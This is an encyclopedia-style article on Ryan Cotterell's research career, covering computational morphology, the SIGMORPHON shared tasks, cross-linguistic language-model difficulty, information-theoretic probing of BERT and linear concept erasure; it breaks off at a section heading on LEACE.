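# Ryan Cotterell: career and research from Johns Hopkins to ETH Zurich

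## Johns Hopkins and the modelling of word forms, to 2021

Ryan Cotterell is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on computational linguistics and the theory of language models. He first researched how a program can learn the parts and forms of individual words from limited evidence, and later studied what neural networks represent.

By Cotterell's account, he first studied cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, focusing on linguistics and computational methods, under Colin Wilson. Jason Eisner then recruited him to a doctorate in computer science there. Facebook, which gave Cotterell a research fellowship in 2018, lists Eisner and David Yarowsky as his joint doctoral advisers. According to its profile, he also spent time at LMU Munich on a Fulbright Fellowship, under Hinrich Schütze. That connection led to a joint paper. *Joint Semantic Synthesis and Morphological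 Analysis of the Derived Word* (Cotterell and Schütze, 2017) presents a model that splits a word such as "questionably" into "question", "able" and "ly" and derives its meaning from the pieces.

According to the Facebook profile, Cotterell won best paper awards at ACL 2017 (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) and EACL 2017 (its European counterpart), and honourable mentions at EMNLP 2015 and NAACL 2016, two other major conferences in the field. The profile does not give the titles of the four papers. Cotterell received the fellowship shortly before completing the doctorate and taking up a post at Cambridge.

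### Why many word forms mean little data

Morphology is the study of how words are built and change form. It includes inflection, which marks grammatical features such as number or tense, as in run, runs, ran and running. Linguists call the dictionary form (run) the lemma and the full table of a word's forms the paradigm.

English has short paradigms. *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2017) uses data drawn largely from the online dictionary Wiktionary, in which an English verb's paradigm has 7 cells and a Spanish verb's has 70. The English portion holds 115,523 forms of 22,765 lemmas, about five each, and the Finnish portion nearly 2.5 million forms of 57,642 lemmas, about 43 each. In Archi, a language of the Caucasus, a single verb has thousands of forms.

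This matters for language models, which learn from examples to assign probabilities to strings of text, usually by predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a character) from the ones before it. In a million words of text, most forms turn up repeatedly if each lemma has five, but many turn up once or never if each has 43. A model that treats every word as an indivisible unit learns nothing about the missing forms. Human speakers can produce forms they have never heard. An English speaker who meets the invented noun "wug" knows that the plural is "wugs".

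### Hidden word parts and the sounds that disguise them

The English plural has at least three pronunciations: an s sound in "cats", a z sound in "dogs" and an extra syllable in "quizzes". Generative linguists explain such variation by assuming one underlying form, here /z/, and sound rules that change it in context. They traditionally work out both by hand. In 2015 Cotterell, Peng and Eisner automated this work in *Modeling Word Forms Using Latent Underlying Morphs and Phonology*.

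Their model assumes that each morpheme (a minimal unit pairing form with meaning) has a single underlying string of sounds. A word's underlying form is its morphemes' strings joined in order. The language's phonology then turns the joined string into a pronunciation, and because it operates on the whole word, the same morpheme can sound different in different words. "Resigns" and "resignation" share the stem /rizajgn/, whose g is silent in the first word and pronounced in the second. The learning program receives the pronunciations and a list of the morphemes in each word, and has to find the underlying strings and the sound rules.

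Cotterell and colleagues gave both unknowns a probability distribution. For an underlying string m of length |m|, over an alphabet of K sounds, the probability is

P(m) = φ · ((1 − φ)/K)^|m|

so all strings of the same length are equally likely and longer ones are less likely. This is deliberately crude, and leaves the phonology to account for whatever is regular in the language. The phonology is a process that reads the underlying string from left to right and at each step substitutes, inserts or deletes a sound (copying counts as substituting a sound for itself). Roughly 50,000 features of the edit and its neighbouring sounds determine the probability of each choice. A prior pulls the feature weights towards zero, which favours a grammar with a few general rules over one with many special cases.

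Fitting the model is difficult because the best stem for "resigns" depends on the rules, which in turn depend on the stems. The program therefore alternates between two steps, using expectation–maximisation. With the rules held fixed, it estimates a distribution over each hidden string by loopy belief propagation, passing scores for candidate strings between words that share a morpheme. The pronunciation of "resignation" raises the score of stems containing a g, while "resigns" raises the score of stems with its own vowel, and /rizajgn/ does reasonably well on both. There are infinitely many possible strings, so the scores are represented by weighted finite-state machines, which can score all of them compactly, though the researchers pruned the candidates to keep the computation feasible. In the second step, the program adjusts the rule weights to make the observed pronunciations more probable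 under those estimates, then repeats the cycle.

Cotterell and colleagues tested whether their analysis predicted pronunciations outside its training data, whereas linguists usually judge such an analysis by whether it describes the known words naturally. They used five exercises from phonology textbooks, with 44 to 102 words each, and sets of 1,000 German, Dutch and English words. After training on 800 words from one of the larger sets, the program's top prediction was right for 94–98% of the held-out words. On the exercises, it was right for 77–100%. A version that joined the parts but learned no real sound rules did clearly worse. Supplying the correct stems by hand barely helped, which is good evidence that the program had found usable stems by itself.

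The test was easier than real language learning in some respects. Every test word consisted of morphemes that had already appeared in training, and the program's input identified them. The larger sets mostly involved one kind of change, the voicing of consonants, because the model could not represent stress or syllable structure. Some stems are also impossible to recover in principle, because if a stem's final consonant is missing from every training word, the data don't show what it was.

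### A probability distribution over vowel systems

The second doctoral paper, *Probabilistic Typology* (Cotterell and Eisner, 2017), is about linguistic typology, the study of how languages vary. One of the field's simplest questions is which vowels tend to occur together in a language. Phoneticians have proposed two principles. Under dispersion, a language's vowels spread out in acoustic space so that listeners can tell them apart. Under focalisation, certain vowels are individually favoured because they are easier to articulate and hear. Cotterell and Eisner turned the two principles into competing probability models and compared their predictions.

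Their data covered 223 languages and 53 vowel symbols. They described each vowel by its first two formants, the frequency peaks that largely distinguish one vowel from another, averaged over the languages that have it. A neural network maps the two formants to a vector, and three models use the vectors to assign a probability to any set of vowels V:

- The Bernoulli process multiplies a separate score for each vowel, p(V) ∝ ∏ φ(v), and so covers focalisation only.
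- The Markov process adds a penalty for every pair of vowels, which grows as their vectors approach each other.
- The determinantal process makes the probability proportional to the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. For two vowels this is (φ₁ φ₂ sin θ)², where φ₁ and φ₂ are the vectors' lengths and θ is the angle between them. Good vowels have long vectors, and two similar vowels have nearly parallel ones, which enclose almost no area, so the pair is improbable.

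Cotterell and Eisner divided the languages into ten groups, fitted the models on eight, tuned them on a ninth and tested them on the tenth, rotating through all ten. In one test, the model had to predict a vowel deleted from an unseen language. With the most flexible network, the Bernoulli process was right 69.6% of the time, the Markov process 72.1% and the determinantal process 73.2%. When one or two vowels might be missing, the scores were 53.2%, 57.9% and 58.2%.

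Dispersion therefore helps, but only by a few points. Much of what is predictable about a vowel system comes from how common each vowel is, and a model that only records these frequencies cannot explain them. The flexible network also had an unfair advantage, because it could learn which symbols phoneticians prefer as well as which sounds languages use. Versions restricted to an interpretable two-dimensional space scored lower, though the determinantal process still matched or beat the others in that setting.

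A more basic objection is that the 223 languages in the sample are not independent, because related languages inherit their vowels from a common ancestor. Cotterell and Eisner accepted this and claimed only that their distribution describes the languages that exist. They said that a theory of which systems are natural would have to model how languages descend and change. The next year, in *A Deep Generative Model of Vowel Formant Typology*, Cotterell and Eisner (2018) dropped a different simplification by modelling vowels as points in acoustic space instead of as symbols, using 233 languages.

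### The SIGMORPHON shared tasks

Cotterell also organised competitions on inflection, called shared tasks, for SIGMORPHON, the Association for Computational Linguistics' special interest group on computational morphology and phonology. In a shared task, teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same hidden test data. In a basic item, such as the example in SIGMORPHON (2018), a system receives the lemma "run" and the tag "present participle" and must produce "running". It has to add the right ending and double the n, and infer when to do so from examples of other words. Harder items supply an inflected form such as "ran" instead of the lemma, a problem known as reinflection.

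The first edition, in 2016, covered 10 languages and received 9 systems. Cotterell was first author of the organisers' paper, *The SIGMORPHON 2016 shared task* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2016), which described the systems and results. Some teams extracted explicit editing rules from aligned pairs of words, and others relied on linguistic analysis of stems and affixes. A third group used recurrent neural networks from machine translation to translate letters instead of words, and took the first three places. The winning system, by Katharina Kann and Schütze in Munich, averaged above 95% accuracy.

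Those systems had more than 10,000 training pairs per language, far more than anyone has for most languages. For the 2017 task, Cotterell, again first author, and the other organisers raised the number of languages to 52 and had teams train on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They also supplied a simple baseline that memorises changes at the beginnings and ends of words. Given German "schielen" and its participle "geschielt", for example, it can derive "gekauft" from "kaufen". All but one of the teams submitted neural systems. The table gives the average accuracy over the 52 languages, as reported by Cotterell and colleagues, for the baseline and two of the entries.

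| System | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 37.9% | 64.7% | 77.8% |
| University of Zurich (overall winner) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 95.1% |
| National Institute of Informatics and University of Tokyo | 1.3% | 65.1% | 91.5% |

The neural network in the bottom row had no help with small data. It beat the rules by almost 14 points with 10,000 examples but produced almost nothing correct with 100. The Zurich system processed each word letter by letter with a bias towards copying, a sensible default when inflection leaves most of a word unchanged. Other successful teams generated artificial training pairs. Cotterell and colleagues thought these methods probably explained more of the difference in performance between neural systems than the choice of architecture did. A separate contest, in which systems completed partly filled paradigms, drew only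 three submissions. The Munich team won, scoring 82.0% against the baseline's 65.8% after training on 50 complete paradigms.

The 2018 edition, for which Cotterell was again first author of the organisers' paper, covered 103 languages. It added a task in which systems had to infer the required form of a word from the surrounding sentence, without a tag specifying it. In 2019 the focus moved to whether knowledge of a well-documented language helps with a poorly documented one, tested across 100 language pairs. *The SIGMORPHON 2019 Shared Task* (McCarthy, Vylomova and colleagues, 2019), whose twelve authors included Cotterell, reports that every submission had a neural component and that every team in the inflection task beat the baselines on accuracy, though not on the number of wrong letters.

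The 2020 inflection task tested whether systems worked beyond the languages they were developed on, since a high average over familiar languages can hide a design that suits only those languages. Teams developed their systems on 45 languages from five families and then had to apply them to 45 more, many from other families, according to *The NYU-CUBoulder Systems for SIGMORPHON 2020 Task 0 and Task 2* (2020). Cotterell was by then one of a much larger group of organisers, and *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (Vylomova, White and colleagues, 2020) lists him as one of the task's two contacts. The series continued until at least 2024, according to SIGMORPHON's *Shared Tasks*.

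### Are some languages harder to model?

The competitions measured inflection in isolation. Cotterell's group at Johns Hopkins also studied whether rich inflection hampers a language model working on running text, and changed its answer within a year.

*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) compares how well language models predict text in 21 languages. It uses the proceedings of the European Parliament, so the content is the same in each language. The researchers measured how many bits a model needs to encode each utterance, where fewer bits mean better prediction. The usual measure, bits per character, is misleading across writing systems because some use more letters for the same sound. German spells with four letters, tsch, a sound that Czech writes with one, so the same number of bits looks smaller when divided by the length of the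 German spelling. The researchers therefore divided by the length of the English version for every language. They trained two kinds of model, one based on counts of short sequences and the other a recurrent neural network that reads characters. They then compared the scores with the number of inflectional categories each language distinguishes, which is 6 for English and 198 for Finnish.

The neural network's predictions were worse for languages with more inflection (a rank correlation of 0.59, p < 0.005). When the researchers replaced every word with its lemma and trained again, the correlation disappeared (−0.13). Finnish was much harder than English in its full forms (1.05 bits per English character against 0.85), but slightly easier once both were lemmatised (0.79 against 0.83). Cotterell and colleagues concluded that inflection was the main cause of the difficulty. They left open whether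 the endings carry extra information that no model could predict or whether the models were missing predictable patterns. Lemmatising cannot separate the two explanations, because it removes the endings along with any information they carry.

Twenty-one languages, eighteen of them Indo-European, make a narrow sample. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bible translations in 62 languages, for a total of 69 languages from 13 families. They also replaced simple totals with a statistical model of the bits y needed for sentence i in language j:

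y_ij = n_i · exp(d_j) · exp(ε_ij)

Here n_i is the amount of content in the sentence, shared by all its translations, d_j is the difficulty of the language, and ε_ij is noise. Separating content from language lets researchers compare languages even when some translations are missing from the test data. The language models were again recurrent networks, better tuned than before. One took characters as input and the other took frequent pieces of words.

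The correlation with inflection did not reappear in the parliamentary data. It was 0.09 for the chunk model and 0.11 for the character model, neither distinguishable from zero. German was the hardest language, with a modest inflection count of 38, while Lithuanian, with 152, was among the easiest. Finnish was much easier for the new models than for the earlier ones, and Mielke and colleagues suspected that a few such outliers had produced the original result. Word order, the preference for prefixes or suffixes, and the distance between grammatically linked words also did not predict difficulty after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

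Two simpler quantities did correlate with how hard a language was to model. These were the length of the text in characters for the character model and the number of distinct words in the training text for the chunk model. The number of distinct words gave the strongest correlation of all on the Bibles (p < 10⁻¹¹).

Although the 2019 study covered 69 languages, Mielke and colleagues had inflection counts only for the 21 parliamentary languages, so they retested the original claim on the same languages as before, with new models and a new measure of difficulty. Among those languages, the inflection count and the number of distinct words correlate at about 0.69. Since the number of distinct words predicts difficulty well on the Bibles, the inflection count might too. The 2019 study removed the evidence for the 2018 claim, but the researchers wrote that the claim "may very well hold true after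 all".

They suggested that the vocabulary effect arises because the Bibles may be too small to train a model on all the units that a language with a large vocabulary needs. On this explanation, the difficulty is that the model sees too few examples of each form, and inflection matters to the extent that it multiplies forms. Work on the question has continued beyond the recurrent networks of 2019 and includes *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026).

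## Cambridge, the move to ETH Zurich and the measurement of what representations encode, 2018 to 2021

LINGUIST List's *28.4354, Jobs* advertised Cambridge lectureships in natural language processing for applicants with expertise in machine learning, to start on 1 October 2018 or soon after. A departmental report by the University of Cambridge (2018), describing the department as of that September, names Cotterell and Andreas Vlachos as the two people due to join its language group in October. A British lectureship of this kind is roughly equivalent to an American tenure-track assistant professorship.

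The ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, appointed Cotterell tenure-track assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich at its meeting of 11 and 12 December 2019. Its announcement, *26 new professors appointed at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2019), describes Cotterell as "currently a doctoral student and Lecturer at the University of Cambridge", although the doctorate was at Johns Hopkins. *Jason Michael Eisner*, a page in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctoral advisers and their students, dates the degree to 2019, but the Cambridge report had called Cotterell a former doctoral student more than a year before the Swiss announcement. Most likely, Cotterell began lecturing before finishing the degree in 2019, and the board's description was slightly out of date or only just still true. Cotterell kept an affiliation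 with Cambridge after moving to Zurich.

Cotterell's earlier research was on how a program could learn the structure of words. By 2019 large neural networks were doing well on many language tasks without built-in linguistic structure, and researchers wanted to know whether the networks had learned it themselves. Several Cambridge students worked with Cotterell on this question in these years. The group's main early answer was *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020). Tiago Pimentel, Josef Valvoda, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ran Zmigrod were at Cambridge, and Adina Williams was at Facebook AI Research.

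### Probes, and the case for keeping them simple

A neural network that processes a sentence computes a representation of each word, a vector of several hundred numbers. In BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, the vector depends on the whole sentence, so "love" receives one vector in "love is blind", where it is a noun, and another in "greed can blind love". People can't tell the part of speech by looking at the numbers, so researchers run the network over sentences that linguists have annotated, collect the vectors, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the annotation from the vector alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the researchers may conclude that the network represents parts of speech.

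A powerful probe might learn the task from its own training data and rely little on the network's representation. Many researchers therefore preferred simple probes, often linear ones, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They reasoned that a simple probe could find structure already laid out in the representation but couldn't construct it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) made the best case for this view in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In an invented example, one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random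 labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the second. Its success is weaker evidence about the network because it does nearly as well on random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs a baseline but disputed the use of the control task. It gives each word exactly one label, whereas real words such as "love" can be ambiguous. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for an unfamiliar word. If 10% of the words in the test text are new and the most common label covers 20% of them, the table scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 92%, with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at building such tables. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise probes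 for memorising words, since people also have to do so when they learn a language.

The two sides also interpreted the same experiment differently. Hewitt and Liang had probed ELMo, a network slightly older than BERT, for parts of speech. ELMo's second layer did no better than its input layer, which doesn't use context, when they used a small neural probe, but it did better with a linear one. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to trust the more selective linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the neural probe was still not strong enough, and that the linear result showed only that the information was easier to extract from the second layer. In saying so, they conceded that the layers differ in a way the amount of information doesn't capture.

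### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Informally, researchers described probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a linguistic property. Pimentel and colleagues took the phrase literally. Let T be the property, for instance a word's part of speech, and R the representation. The entropy of T is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone looks at the representation:

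H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(T) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

The researcher cannot compute H(T|R) directly, because that would require the true probability of each tag given each vector. A probe supplies an approximation, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over words and their correct tags, and it is low when the probe gives the correct tags high probability. It splits into two parts:

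cross-entropy of the probe = H(T|R) + average KL(p‖q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy can never be lower than H(T|R), and subtracting it from H(T) gives a figure no higher than the true mutual information:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

In the noun-and-verb case, H(T) = 1 bit, so a simple probe with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that the representation contains at least 0.6 bits about the property. A larger probe with a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits raises that minimum to 0.75 bits. The representation is the same in both cases, so the simple probe missed 0.15 bits that the larger one detected. On this definition, a researcher should therefore always use the best probe available, however complex.

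This also changes what it means for a probe to have "just learned the task". The probe's only input is the vector, and the researcher tests the probe on sentences outside its training data. The probe may memorise that "table" is usually a noun, but it can use this only if it can recognise "table" from the vector, in which case the vector contains the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing. The argument is sound if the goal is to measure mutual information. In practice the bound is an estimate, since the researcher computes the cross-entropy on a finite sample of words.

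### The sentence already contains everything

The definition has a consequence that nearly destroys the enterprise. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no computation on R can increase what it reveals about T:

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R)) for any function c

BERT computes its vectors from a sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, whatever BERT learned in training.

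They don't contain less, either. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. There are countably many possible sentences and uncountably many real vectors, so an exact coincidence has probability zero (they set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers). If every vector is unique, one can in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. Recovering the sentence is also a computation, so the inequality applies in the other direction as well, and

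I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S))

The proof does not depend on training. It would also work if someone assigned a random vector to each word in every possible sentence and recorded the assignments. Those vectors would be useless to any practical program, yet they would contain exactly as much information about grammar as BERT's. So if "knowing" grammar means having representations that contain grammatical information, then any network that keeps its inputs distinct knows grammar, regardless of what it has learned.

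### What BERT added in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues nonetheless ran the measurements, comparing BERT with baselines they called control functions. A control function c deliberately throws away part of the representation. Theirs discarded the context: it mapped the vector back to the word's identity and then looked up a fixed vector for that word. They defined the gain as the information lost in doing so:

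G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

If the probes are perfect and the control keeps the word's identity, the gain is how much information the rest of the sentence adds about a word's part of speech once the word itself is known. This is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and Pimentel and colleagues accepted that it is not a property of BERT.

The researchers used two sets of fixed vectors, fastText and one-hot. The fastText vectors come from a separate model trained for each language. The one-hot vectors give each word its own arbitrary code, which the probe has to learn to interpret from the annotated data. They also used multilingual BERT, a single network for all the languages. The tasks were to identify a word's part of speech and to label the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. For each estimate, the researchers trained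 50 neural probes of varying size, picked the one that did best on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on test data.

In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT, 0.39 with fastText and 0.64 with one-hot vectors. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The table gives the gains over fastText that Pimentel and colleagues reported for all eleven languages.

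| Language | Parts of speech | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| English | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | −0.8% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | −4.2% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 2.8% | 8.0% |

BERT beat the baseline on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat the baseline on grammatical relations in all eleven, though by less than 5% in five of them. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech labelling is a poor test of what a network does with context, because most words are not very ambiguous. BERT's vectors were still informative. Probes using them removed at least 76% of the uncertainty about parts of speech in every language and at least 65% of the uncertainty about relations. The gains were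 low because the fixed vectors also removed most of that uncertainty.

The true gain cannot be below zero, so the negative figures come from errors in the estimates. Each of the two cross-entropies exceeds the corresponding true entropy by an unknown amount, and these errors don't cancel when one is subtracted from the other. In Turkish, the probe's cross-entropy was evidently closer to the true entropy with fastText than with BERT. The small gains are uncertain for the same reason. Marathi had only 2,997 words for training and 412 for testing.

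The fastText baseline did better than the one-hot baseline in every language and on both tasks, often by a wide margin. In Tamil, the remaining uncertainty about parts of speech was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 with one-hot vectors. Yet one-hot vectors preserve the identity of every word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as fastText vectors, which are computed from the word. The difference must come from how easily a probe learned to use the information, although the experiment was designed to measure the amount of information. A one-hot vector gives a probe no basis for classifying a word that was not in its training data, whereas fastText places that word near words that behave similarly.

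### Counting the effort

Pimentel and colleagues ended by recommending that the field study ease of extraction, which they did not try to define. They noted that the number of layers in a probe would not be an adequate measure of it, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) objected on practical grounds to using accuracy as the measure, because it is often nearly as high for an untrained network with random weights as for a trained one, and for random labels as for real ones. They proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. One of their two methods, online coding, sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. Both sides then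 train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits transmitted.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each equally likely to be noun or verb, which take 1 bit each to encode without a probe. With one representation, the probe needs 100 examples before it can reduce this to 0.2 bits per label. With another, it needs 500. If the probe is trained only once, the totals are 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits and 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. The two probes end up equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would show no difference, even though the second representation requires far more data. The other method, variational coding, also counts the complexity of the probe itself. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agreed and gave more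 stable results than accuracy.

This answers the objection that a random code contains as much information as BERT, since a random code would have an enormous description length. But the result now depends on the researcher's choice of probe. A representation that is easy for one kind of probe may be hard for another, and the method does not determine which kind is right. Mutual information cannot distinguish the two codes because it does not depend on the probe.

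Cotterell's group tried two approaches of its own. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Naomi Saphra, Williams and Cotterell trained probes of many levels of complexity on each representation and plotted their accuracy against their complexity. The probes for which no other was both simpler and more accurate form a curve, and a larger area under it means the representation does better across the whole range of complexity. On part-of-speech labelling, fastText sometimes still beat BERT. The researchers blamed the task and moved to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must work out the grammatical structure of the entire sentence. There BERT and similar networks were far ahead of the fixed vectors. The low gains in the earlier study therefore owed a good deal to easy tasks. The curve still requires a measure of complexity, and the researchers offered several without showing that any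 one of them was correct.

Pimentel and Cotterell revised the definition of information in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). Ordinary mutual information assumes that the true probabilities are known, and someone who knew them could read grammar from a coded book as easily as from the original. Pimentel and Cotterell replaced this ideal reader with an agent that starts with certain beliefs and updates them on a limited set of examples. They defined information as the amount by which seeing the representation improves the agent's predictions. Decoding the book helps such an agent predict, so processing can add information, contrary to the data-processing inequality. More training data can add information too. Information can even be negative, if the representation makes the agent's predictions worse. Something like this had happened with the Turkish probe in 2020,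 when it counted as an estimation error, but under the new framework it is a legitimate result. The framework defines ease of extraction precisely, but the definition depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which in an experiment are determined by the design of the probe.

### The same problem with algorithms

Probing can show that a property is recoverable from a network, but not that the network uses it. The group's later work on concept erasure, which removes a property from the representations, addresses that gap. Another approach, causal abstraction, is used to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables, then change the states and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Because they intervene in the network, this approach seems safer than probing for drawing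 conclusions about how the network works.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Pimentel, but not Cotterell, shows that it has the same weakness. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. They also did this in practice, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They took language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and trained maps under which the models' responses to intervention matched the algorithm's 100% of the time. The match came from the maps rather than the models, a problem that powerful probes share.

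Most researchers avoid this result by allowing only linear maps. That restriction is reasonable if networks store their variables linearly, but whether they do is an open question, and a method that assumes linearity cannot test it. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow once the restriction is lifted.

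## Removing and changing concepts inside language models, 2022 to 2026

A small network described in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows how a probe can find a value that the network never uses. The network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k and the third k. The output copies only the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that unit would not change the output.

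Large networks can behave in the same way. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In both models, probes on the full representation were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Changing the representation along one direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but no intervention at BAGEL's most promising layers had a selective effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further and does not count probing alone as research into a network's mechanisms.

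One way to intervene is to remove the property and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Cotterell worked on this method, called concept erasure, with Shauli Ravfogel and Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University. It is also used in fairness, to try to stop a classifier from relying on gender or race.

### A game between a projection and a classifier

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up removal as a game. A projection P deletes up to k directions from every representation x_n, and a linear classifier with weights θ tries to predict the concept label y_n from what is left:

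min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(y_n, g(θᵀ P x_n))

Here g turns the weighted sum into a prediction, and ℓ is the loss, which is high when the prediction is bad. Training the classifier lowers the loss, while the projection is chosen to raise it as much as possible. The limit on k prevents the trivial solution of deleting everything.

If the classifier is a linear regression, deleting the direction given by the covariance between representation and label solves the game exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for logistic regression, the usual method for predicting classes. A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it, so an optimiser cannot move gradually from one projection to another. Their method, R-LACE, therefore allows matrices that shrink a direction part of the way. These matrices form a convex set called the Fantope, in which the eigenvalues lie between 0 and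 1 and have a fixed sum. The program alternates between a step that improves the classifier and a step that improves the matrix, moving the matrix back into the set each time. The final matrix was close to a true projection.

The researchers first tried R-LACE on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Before any deletion, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After R-LACE deleted one direction, the classifier's accuracy fell to almost 50%, which is chance. An older method, INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it relies on, had not reduced accuracy to chance after deleting 20 directions. R-LACE otherwise changed the vectors little, and their correlation with human judgements of word similarity went from 0.399 to 0.392.

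The second test used BERT's representations of short biographies, labelled by gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. The gap in the last column is the difference between a profession classifier's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession, averaged over professions as a root mean square.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
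|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of performance on the main task, but about three quarters of the gender gap remained. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. Hiding gender from a linear classifier evidently does not make decisions fair. Two nonlinear classifiers could also still recover gender from the edited GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy.

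### What a later classifier can recover

Researchers may erase gender from representations and then train a linear classifier on them for another task, such as predicting professions, hoping that its predictions will reveal nothing about gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed that this holds, under a restriction, when the classifier chooses between two professions, but can fail when it chooses among more.

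They call representations guarded if the best classifier in a chosen family reduces uncertainty about the concept by less than some small amount ε. This is the earlier bound on mutual information, limited to one family of probes. Suppose the new classifier outputs "nurse" or "surgeon" depending on which side of a flat boundary the representation falls. Guessing gender from that output is then a linear prediction of gender, because the output shows only the side of the boundary. If the representations are guarded against such predictions, the output cannot reveal more than ε about gender. The proof covers classifiers that assign one fixed probability on each side of the boundary.

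The argument fails with four classes. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of people at four points, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups then have the mean (0, 0), and logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But a four-class classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can identify the quadrant, and therefore the gender, because choosing the highest of its four linear scores is a nonlinear operation.

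The same four points show why the two-class result needs its restriction. A boundary that cuts off only the corner (1, 1) identifies half of the women with certainty, although logistic regression could not predict gender from the points. The theorem does not apply to them because they are guarded against logistic regression but not against classifiers that output one fixed probability on each side of a boundary.

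This matters for language models because their last layer chooses among many tokens in this way. Researchers had previously argued that such a layer could not recover a concept after linear erasure.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested both results on the BERT biographies after applying R-LACE. Classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked little about gender. When the researchers instead trained a classifier to produce whatever labels would best reveal gender, 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover it completely. This proves such a leak is possible, but an ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to produce those labels and may leak much less.

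### LEACE and the smallest linear edit

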